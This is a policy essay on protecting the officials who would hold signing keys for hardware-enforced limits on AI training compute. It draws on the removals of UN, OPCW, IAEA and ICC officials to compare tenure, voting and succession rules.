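Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority of signatories, or even just one, extend the existing rules when they cannot agree on new ones. If one signature is enough, a signatory could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres, whose chips would have no way to detect that the new rules existed. If a majority is necessary, a powerful state could still block both new rules and extensions by emptying enough seats.

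### Seven holders and three empty seats

Suppose seven officials hold keys and a run needs approval from two-thirds of them, which means five signatures. Three favour a run and four refuse, so it cannot go ahead. A state that wants the run gets some of the four removed and blocks their replacement. The table shows what happens when the two-thirds is calculated from filled seats only and when it is calculated from all seven.

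| Refusers removed | Holders left | Two-thirds of the holders left | In favour | Run if empty seats do not count | Run if they count (five signatures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Approved | Blocked, like every other run |

If empty seats do not count, three removals turn a clear defeat into a victory without anyone changing their mind, because the third lowers the threshold to three. The first two have no visible effect, so other governments could mistake them for unrelated staff disputes.

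If empty seats do count, the state has blocked all runs, because only four holders remain and every decision needs five signatures. After two removals, the other five could still act, but any one of them could block any decision.

A state would not need to dismiss every keyholder it wanted gone. At the WTO, the United States only had to wait for the judges' terms to run out. A state with a say over successors could gain more by replacing two of the four refusers with people who favoured the run. It would then have its five signatures, and a full set of keyholders would look much healthier from outside than empty seats would.

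Who counts the signatures partly determines which of the last two columns applies. Petrie and Aarne's code requires a fixed number of signatures, even after a holder leaves, so the chips in the example would still require five. An update could lower the number, but if that update also needed five signatures, the four remaining holders could not approve it.

The threshold could be lowered more easily if the chips did not check each holder's signature. Suppose the seven holders vote as a council and a secretariat then signs for them with a single key. The chips would receive one valid signature whatever the council had decided and however it had counted the votes. The council's rules of procedure would determine whether an empty seat mattered, much as the OPCW's rules determined in 2002 that abstentions did not. The council could also reinterpret or amend its rules, and cryptography would not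 prevent this.

How many keyholders a state needs on its side also depends on what it wants them to do.

| Signatures needed, of seven | Friendly holders needed to approve something | Friendly holders needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |

Aarne and Petrie prefer a small set of signatories who must all agree, since a government could be outvoted under any other arrangement and major states would probably insist on a veto. Unanimity would make it very hard for a state to push through an unpopular run by pressure, because it would have to win over or replace every objector. But new safety rules would be very easy to stop, because a rule would fail if even one signatory thought the risk was acceptable. A state that opposed a restriction would need influence over only one holder.

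Petrie and colleagues mention licences that would be valid with a signature from any one of several governments. No government could then shut down a rival's chips unless all the others agreed, but a state refused by six governments could still go to a seventh.

### Three months, fifteen months and a few minutes

The campaign against Bustani lasted about three months, and the tribunal ruled 15 months after the vote. A keyholder who had already decided could sign in minutes. The comparison is rough, since careful holders might study a run for weeks before signing, and Ansari lists the delay that approval would add to training as another open question. Still, the difference is so large that these details hardly matter.

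According to Belfield, the most capable AI systems take months to train. If an acting head approved a training run the day after a dismissal, the developer could finish it and start using the system well before a tribunal as quick as Bustani's ruled on the dismissal. If licences lasted three months, someone other than the dismissed head would have held the key for four or five renewals by the time of the ruling.

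A refusal is also much easier to reverse than an approval. A state that is refused can ask again next month, or ask the next holder, and it needs only one approval. Once it has trained its model, no ruling can undo the training.

The hardware may offer a partial remedy. Petrie and colleagues describe rules that would encrypt a trained model so that it could run only on other controlled chips. Keyholders could then still restrict the model's use by letting the licences lapse, if the people who now held the keys wanted to. This would not work if the developer had been able to copy the model onto ordinary chips.

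Because signing takes only a few minutes, a state could also try to get the holder's cooperation with a private threat or an offer of a later job. The Americans needed a two-thirds majority in the conference to remove Bustani, and everyone could see them collecting the votes. A holder who gave in to private pressure would keep the post, and there would be no campaign or vote.

Other governments might not find out if a holder secretly gave in to pressure. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is easy to prove that somebody signed something, because the signature is the proof. Proving that somebody did not sign is much harder, and would probably need evidence from every device that contains the key. An innocent holder suspected of secretly approving a run, or of extending old rules for one country's chips, might therefore be unable to clear their name, which would give a hostile government a plausible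 reason to demand their removal.

If each signature identifies the signer, as in Petrie and Aarne's code, the state applying the pressure would know from a missing signature who had refused. Keyholders who could seek another term would be in the same position as judges of the European Court of Human Rights before 2010, who could also seek reappointment.

### Where the comparison with Bustani fails

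Bustani could not physically stop the United States. He could annoy it by inviting Iraq to join the Convention or by insisting on inspections, but it was free to ignore him, and it invaded Iraq after he had gone. A keyholder could block a run by refusing to approve it, so a state would have a stronger reason to act against the holder. It could also leave the holder alone and bypass the key.

The dispute over Bosnia is a better guide to how a state might put pressure on a key holder than the dispute at the OPCW. The Americans got the UN's consent to air strikes from Kofi Annan while Boutros-Ghali was out of reach. They didn't block Boutros-Ghali's reappointment until 15 months later, as a separate matter. A state that urgently needed a compute key might likewise look for someone else in the office who could release it.

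A government that hosts the chips has more direct options. It could seize the data centre, but it would still lack the signatures and have to defeat the controls on the chips. Ansari thinks that a well-equipped state could open up a chip and alter its circuits, but that doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture is a more serious risk, because it would be present in every chip from that production run. Aarne and Petrie also worry that somebody might discover a software flaw that disables the controls on a very large number of chips at once.

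Countries that make the chips would have an advantage here. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the public keys go into each device during assembly, so whoever supervises the factory could try to change the list of keyholders on new chips without removing anybody from office. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and Ansari expects importing countries to resist a system that gives the producing states so much power over them.

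Ansari argues that protection against tampering does not have to be perfect, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. This works against a state that wants to cheat in secret, but a state that has decided to break the agreement openly does not care what inspectors will find. Petrie and Aarne therefore want chips that destroy themselves when tampered with. Self-destruction would not help if the state found a way to tamper without triggering it.

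A state could also leave the agreement. If the agreement relied only on checking what each country's chips had done, a state could quit overnight and use all its chips however it liked. If the chips enforced the rules themselves, it would have to start making ordinary chips again, and Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. They present this as an advantage because other states would have time to react.

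Chips that are hard to bypass would make the keyholder a more attractive target, because a state that can easily bypass the chips has little reason to pressure the person who holds the key. Building a new supply chain would take years, whereas removing Bustani took three months.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when a state would break an agreement. Count the value of keeping the agreement as 1, and the value of losing the AI race, or of a catastrophe for everyone, as 0. Let *V* be the value of winning, *c* the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable as long as

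*V* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should stay in the agreement unless breaking it first would give the state at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold drops to 56%. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much governments want to win.

In the model, the other side also abandons the restrictions once it detects the breach. That may not happen if the state breaks no rules and instead gets a keyholder dismissed by a lawful vote. Its rivals could spend months arguing over whether this was a breach while their own chips stayed restricted. The state's chance of winning would rise in the meantime, so an agreement that looked stable against open defection could still fail.

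The holder could put pressure on the state too. Bustani kept his powers until the vote, and a keyholder facing dismissal would as well. For three months the holder could keep refusing the run that started the dispute. The holder could also approve a rival's run, help extend a rule that the hostile state wanted to end, or destroy the key. In the example with seven holders, losing any three keys would leave four, too few to approve an update replacing the missing ones if that needed five signatures.

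This might make a government hesitate to start a public campaign and encourage it to make a quiet offer first. But it is also a strong reason to cut off a holder's access to the key as soon as dismissal proceedings begin. The state could then take away a holder's access by opening proceedings, even if they never ended in dismissal.

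## Which rules on tenure would protect a keyholder, and what would they cost?

A rule on tenure helps a keyholder only if it takes effect before somebody else gets the key. A court victory like Bustani's, 15 months after his dismissal, would come too late. The table shows how five possible rules would probably have affected the three American campaigns if the UN, the OPCW and the IAEA had already adopted them.

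| Rule | Boutros-Ghali, 1996 | Bustani, 2002 | ElBaradei, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single seven-year term | Stays until the end of 1998 | No effect | Has to leave in late 2004 |
| Removal only for misconduct found by an independent body | No effect | Probably stays | No effect |
| Removal only by two-thirds of all members | No effect | Stays | No effect |
| Stays in post until a court has ruled | No effect | Stays, and then wins in July 2003 | No effect |
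| Stays in post until a successor takes over | Stays while an ally blocks every successor | Stays three more months | Harder to block |

Only the right to stay until a successor takes over would have helped all three men, and a single term would have harmed ElBaradei.

### A single long term

In September 1996, during the campaign against Boutros-Ghali, former UN officials Erskine Childers and Brian Urquhart published a book arguing for a single seven-year term for the Secretary-General. The book, a revision of their 1990 study, also called for an organized search for candidates. Albright objected to "a bureaucratic process", according to Global Policy Forum. In 1997 the General Assembly agreed to consider a single term before the next appointment, and before the 2016 selection a coalition of campaign groups called 1 for 7 Billion asked for one again. Secretaries-General still serve five-year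 terms and can seek a second.

Boutros-Ghali took office in January 1992, so a seven-year term would have lasted until the end of 1998. This rule would have given him two more years, which he later wrote he would have accepted, and there would have been no reappointment vote for Washington to veto in 1996.

ElBaradei took office in December 1997. Under the same rule he would have had to leave at the end of November 2004, a year before his second term ended. The Americans were then looking for someone to replace him, and their campaign to do so failed.

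Under a single term, Bustani would have had until May 2004, but the United States wanted him out by early 2002, so it would still have tried to remove him. A single term can even make removal more tempting. A government that dislikes an OPCW head in a first four-year term can wait and stop the renewal with only a blocking minority. Without a renewal vote, it must either put up with the official or collect the votes for a dismissal.

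The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, elects its chief prosecutor for a single nine-year term. Karim Khan won the post in 2021, and the member states dismissed him in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Karim Khan dismissed* (2026). His case concerned alleged misconduct, not renewal, but it shows that a long term alone does not prevent removal.

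A single term is probably still worth having for keyholders. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights became more critical of their own governments once they could no longer seek reappointment, and a keyholder who doesn't need votes for another term should likewise find it easier to refuse. The main drawback is that the members would have to keep a bad keyholder for longer.

### Removal only for misconduct

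Bob Rigg, who resigned from the OPCW in protest at Bustani's dismissal, compared Bustani's job to that of an auditor-general, who checks a government's accounts. In *The evisceration of a disarmament body*, he pointed out that an auditor-general traditionally has legal protection and that Bustani had none. The ILO tribunal came close to providing it by suggesting that only grave misconduct, proved before an independent body, could justify an early dismissal. The American complaints would probably have failed that test.

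The ICC had many more of these procedures than the OPCW, including its own watchdog and a rule on removing the prosecutor. It still took 20 months to deal with Khan's case, and lawyers disagree about whether it followed its own rules.

A junior colleague accused Khan of sexual misconduct, which he denies. The court's watchdog closed the matter in 2024 because she had not made a formal complaint. In November 2024 the president of the assembly of the court's 125 member states gave the case to UN investigators. They gathered more than 5,000 pages of material and reported in December 2025, according to *Process on trial* (Mwende, 2026). Three senior judges reviewed the file for nearly three months. On 9 March 2026 they announced their unanimous opinion that the investigators' findings did not establish misconduct.

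The assembly's Bureau, a committee of 21 member states, rejected that opinion. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, gives the Bureau's vote on 1 April as 15 to 4, with two abstentions. In June the Bureau found that Khan had committed serious misconduct and suspended him, and on 24 July the assembly removed him with 82 votes.

Laucci argues that the Bureau had no power to do this. Under rules the assembly adopted in December 2025, the Bureau could depart from the judges' opinion if they had found misconduct, whether serious or lesser. He thinks it could not if they had found none, though he admits that one of the new rules points the other way. Human rights groups replied that everyone had always understood the judges' opinion as advice. The Assembly of States Parties' *Statement by the ASP Presidency* (2025) supports them on that point, because in June 2025 it described the panel's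 job as assisting the Bureau, but it does not settle what the later rules allowed.

The procedure also split the work badly. The case depended largely on whom to believe, yet investigators collected the evidence, judges assessed it on paper, and a committee of diplomats decided. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, said that the investigators had avoided making findings, so the judges had nothing firm to rule on. James Eadie, a senior British lawyer instructed by Khan's team, had warned the Bureau in November 2025 that judges should hear the witnesses themselves and decide the facts, but they never did. Eadie was working for one side, but his advice looks sound whatever one thinks of the accusation.

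A keyholder would therefore need a body that exists before any dispute, hears witnesses and makes findings that the member states cannot override. The members could then dismiss the holder only after that body found misconduct. They would also have to agree beforehand on the standard of proof. The ICC's judges applied the criminal standard, while the UN's own disciplinary courts accept a somewhat lower one.

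This rule would give a hostile government and its intelligence agencies more reason to look for misconduct, or to invent it, because misconduct would be the only way to remove a keyholder. Officials in the Bush administration reportedly searched ElBaradei's telephone calls for material they could use against him, even though the IAEA had no such rule.

Suspension may be a bigger weakness. Khan stepped aside in May 2025, and his two deputies ran the office for the 14 months before the vote. An innocent keyholder who stepped aside for that long would lose control of the key for most of the period that mattered to the government behind the accusation.

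### Counting every member

The votes of 48 of the OPCW's 145 members were enough to dismiss Bustani in 2002, because abstentions did not count. The ICC's founding treaty requires a majority of all member states to remove the prosecutor, which is 63 of 125, and two-thirds of them to remove a judge. According to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026), 82 states voted to remove Khan, 13 voted to keep him and 15 abstained. The table applies three counting rules to both votes.

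| Votes needed for removal | Bustani: 48 for, 7 against | Khan: 82 for, 13 against |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for and against | 37: removed | 64: removed |
| More than half of all members | 73: stays | 63: removed |
| Two-thirds of all members | 97: stays | 84: stays |

Of the three rules, only the ICC's own gives different results for Bustani and Khan. It would have protected Bustani, whose opponents were a third of the membership, but not Khan, whose opponents were two-thirds, give or take two votes.

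Governments would have behaved differently under different rules, so these results are only a rough guide. If the OPCW had required 73 votes, the United States would have lobbied the 43 states that abstained, and would have needed only 25 of them. If it had required two-thirds of all members, or 97 votes, winning over every abstainer would still have left the United States six short. Thirty countries had also lost their votes by not paying their dues, so the 97 would have had to come from the 115 states that could still vote.

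That is probably too strict. If absent and indebted states count as supporters of the official, a corrupt official could survive because small countries did not attend. The ICC reduced this problem by being lenient with indebted states. The United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* (2026) shows that eleven states faced the loss of their votes before the session on Khan, and that the assembly restored the votes of those that asked. Two others on the original list of requests had paid in the meantime.

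Removing a keyholder should require, at a minimum, a prior finding of misconduct and the votes of more than half of all members, which seems reasonable. Either condition alone would protect less. In Khan's case, the judges found no misconduct and the members outvoted them. A finding with no vote would leave the decision to a small panel that a government could also try to influence.

### Staying until a court rules, or until a successor arrives

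If Bustani had kept his post until the tribunal ruled, he would have been Director-General throughout the invasion of Iraq. Because he won, he would then have served until May 2005. According to Laucci, an appeal does not suspend a removal at the ICC. AP's *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026) reports that there is no appeals process as such, but that Khan can complain to the special labour tribunal in Geneva. That is the ILO tribunal, which heard Bustani's case.

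Courts may also be reluctant to force an agency to take someone back. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, dismissed several employees on 26 January 2024, after Israel accused them of taking part in the Hamas attack of October 2023. One of them, a teacher, went to the agency's dispute tribunal, which ruled 34 months later that the agency had too little evidence to justify dismissing him, without deciding whether the accusation was true. Arab News' *Why did the UN sack Palestinian UNRWA staff* reports that the tribunal told the agency either to cancel the dismissal or to pay him a year's salary, plus $5,000. A government that wanted a keyholder out would be satisfied if the agency paid instead of reinstating them.

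Letting the holder stay in office until the judgment solves that problem but rewards delay. Even a holder who was sure to lose would sue, because a case as long as Bustani's would give them 15 more months, and one as long as the WTO deputies' would give them almost five years. The rule is reasonable only with a deadline. Filing and written arguments took up most of Bustani's 15 months, so a panel only for keyholders, with a short time limit for each step, could probably rule within two or three months.

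Keeping the keyholder in office until a successor takes over sounds simpler, and a similar rule would have defeated the American campaign against the WTO's Appellate Body, because blocking new judges would have kept in place the ones Washington objected to.

Under the same rule, Boutros-Ghali would have stayed in office during the 1996 deadlock, and France, China or Russia could have kept him there for years by vetoing every other candidate. In fact France blocked Annan for a few days and then gave way, partly because it had nothing to gain from an empty post. In 2005, if twelve members of the IAEA's Board had voted against ElBaradei, the rule would have kept him in office until another candidate won 24 votes, and nobody else was running.

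Such a rule therefore shifts power from governments that want the holder gone to governments that want the holder to stay. A state that had captured the keyholder would never agree to a successor. The rule would also undo the single-term limit, since the holder would serve seven years plus however long the deadlock lasted.

Members could elect a small pool of alternates at the same time as the holders, before anyone knew which decisions would be controversial, and draw one by lot when a seat became vacant. A government planning a removal could not then know who would come next. If there were a single named deputy, it would know, and might seek the removal because it preferred the deputy. The drawback is that members would have to vet, pay and guard several people who might never sign anything.

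### Staggered terms and keys that end with the job

Several holders are harder to replace than one if their terms do not all end together. Suppose again that there are seven holders, a run needs five signatures, and four holders refuse. A state that wants the run has to replace two of those four. If all seven terms ended in the same year, it could replace both at once.

If instead one seat comes up each year, in an order unrelated to the holders' opinions, the state has to wait until two refusers have left. The second of four refusers leaves after an average of 2 × (7 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 3.2 years. The wait could be as short as two years, or as long as five if the state's three supporters leave first. The calculation assumes that the state gets the replacement it wants every time, including for its own supporters, so the real wait would often be longer.

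Staggered terms also require an appointment every year, and a powerful state can block each one. Because the Appellate Body's seven members did not all leave at once, the other WTO members had more than two years to fill the seats despite the American blockade, but they never did.

The remaining rule applies only to keys. If a holder left early, the chips would stop accepting that holder's signature, and nobody would receive the key or a new one until the normal process had filled the seat. Neither an acting head nor a deputy could sign. If Bustani had held a key under this rule, Gee would not have inherited it the next day.

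This looks technically possible. In a short talk, *flexHEG*, the AI researcher David Dalrymple (2025) set out requirements for such hardware and said that the keyholders' rules should be open to change by signature, with "a quorum to change the quorum". He suggested that chips could receive new rules as often as every ten minutes, so a cancelled key could stop working almost immediately. The same speed would also help anyone trying to push through a new list of holders, so the chips should probably accept cancellations at once but new holders only after a delay of some months. Dalrymple divided the hardware into six problems and said they were not all solved.

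Cancellation protects refusals much better than approvals. If a run needs five signatures and only three holders favour it, a state that dismisses a refuser still has only three signatures. But a state that wants to stop a run could dismiss supporters until fewer than five are left, and after three departures nobody could approve anything. The pool of alternates would limit how long this lasted, but it would also reintroduce a successor. If the delay before an alternate could sign was longer than a typical dispute, the state would gain little either way.

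The rule would therefore suit a system in which wrongly approving a training run is worse than delaying one. It would work badly if the keyholders also had to sign urgent safety rules. Those rules might need a lower threshold, since a mistaken restriction is easier to undo than a trained model.

### When a keyholder should go quickly

Every rule so far would also make it harder to remove a keyholder who takes a bribe, becomes unable to do the job, or secretly acts for a government. Capture by a government is a realistic worry. Rigg wrote that during the campaign against Bustani, American diplomats met privately with American staff at the OPCW, partly to intimidate Bustani's supporters, and that no American's contract would be extended without the delegation's backing. Rigg is a partisan witness, but pressure of this kind would be easy to apply to a keyholder or to the technicians who guard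 the key.

The 20 months that the ICC needed would be far too long in such a case, because three-month licences would come up for renewal six times during an inquiry of that length.

Strong tenure also leaves the people who work under the official less protected. FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, welcomed the vote on Khan in *International Criminal Court Prosecutor’s removal* (2026) because it confirmed that no elected official of the court is above accountability. FIDH treated American pressure on the court as a separate matter. Khan's accuser told CNN that he was "everyone's boss", and it is hard for a junior employee to complain about someone almost nobody can dismiss.

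Much of this drawback comes from giving the key to an agency head. Most of the 30 American complaints against Bustani were about money, staff and consultation, all part of running the OPCW. A keyholder with no budget and almost no staff would give critics far fewer grounds, honest or not, for demanding a dismissal. They would also have little power over employees who wanted to report something. The keyholder could still be incompetent, but that would mostly mean signing without looking, which the other holders' signatures guard against.

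Members could also separate the power to suspend a keyholder from the power to replace one. A simple majority could suspend a key for, say, 60 days while an independent panel heard the case. The seat would stay empty, the chips would still require five signatures, and the key would then work again unless the panel had found misconduct. A state that wanted its run approved would gain nothing by suspending a keyholder who refused to sign.

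A state that wanted to delay somebody else's run could still suspend a keyholder who supported it, and might do so again when the 60 days were over. Limiting each holder to one suspension, unless new evidence appeared, would prevent the repeat. This arrangement would not have satisfied people who thought Khan should go at once, or those who thought he should never have stepped aside. It seems acceptable for a compute key, since a false accusation would at worst remove one signature for two months.

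### What if a state ignores the rules?

No rule on tenure effectively prevents a powerful state from stopping its payments, leaving the organization or punishing the official directly. The United States is not a member of the ICC, so it had no vote on Khan, but it had already imposed sanctions on him and about a dozen other judges and officials over the court's investigations into Israeli leaders and American troops. Five member states have announced their withdrawal from the court, although at least three did so before Washington began urging others to leave in July 2026.

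After the vote, a State Department spokesman welcomed Khan's removal and said it would not affect American plans to dismantle the court, according to Prothom Alo's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation*. Some of Khan's supporters believe the removal served American and Israeli interests. It may have, but the accusation came from his own staff, and Palestine's ambassador to the Netherlands denied that the vote was a proxy for the Gaza cases. The sanctions did affect the procedure, because they kept Khan from attending the assembly in New York. A keyholder's hearing should therefore take place somewhere the accused can go.

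Financial pressure can override an agency's rules even when its leaders mean well. When Israel accused the UNRWA employees, the agency's head dismissed them at once without the usual disciplinary steps, saying he had to protect the aid operation. Donors suspended about $450 million anyway. According to Rigg, the OPCW had almost no reserves in 2002, so a threat to withhold the American share of its budget was a threat to close it. A body that does little except hold keys would be cheap to run, and its members could pay several years' costs in advance. Paying in advance is one of the few protections that would have cost almost nothing and might have changed votes in 2002.

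Rules still make removal harder for a state that wants to act lawfully. In 2002 the United States spent three months collecting votes to remove the OPCW's head rather than leaving the organization. Under the ICC's counting rule, it would have needed 25 more votes. Winning them might have required more offers or threats in more capitals, with more chances of a leak. The press report about ElBaradei's telephone calls was such a leak, and it strengthened his position.

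Delay matters because interests change. By the spring of 2003, Iraq was no longer a reason to remove Bustani. A state that had to wait through a 60-day suspension, a hearing and a vote might find that its rival had already agreed to terms, or that its own developers could train the model with less computing power. But a delay of a few months would do little to stop a government that plans years ahead and starts its removal campaign early.

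Clear rules also make a breach easier to recognize. Other governments might not see a lawful vote against a keyholder as a violation of the agreement. If the agreement says that nobody may replace a holder without a published finding of misconduct, a replacement without one is immediately a violation, and governments can decide how to respond without arguing about motives. The ICC's case was harder for outsiders to judge because the ballot was secret and the assembly kept the investigators' report and the judges' opinion confidential. Privacy was a good reason for this secrecy in a case of alleged sexual misconduct, but it would be a weaker one if the charge was that a holder had refused to sign.

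Member states can also rewrite the rules during a dispute, which may be more dangerous than open defiance. The ICC's assembly adopted its new disciplinary procedure in December 2025, more than a year after UN investigators began working on Khan's case. Early in the July session it rejected a motion from Sierra Leone that would have made removal harder, according to WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). The changes may all have been sensible, but Khan's lawyers could say that his judges' employers had changed the procedure after seeing the accusation. A keyholder agreement could bar new rules from applying to cases that have already begun.

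It could go further and put some of the rules in the chips. Dalrymple wants updates that permanently limit what later updates can do, so that governments can make promises they cannot take back. The keyholders could use one to set the number of signatures and the waiting period for a new holder, and no later vote could change either on chips already in use. If the waiting period proved too long, or too many holders died at once, nobody could correct the problem until the chips wore out.
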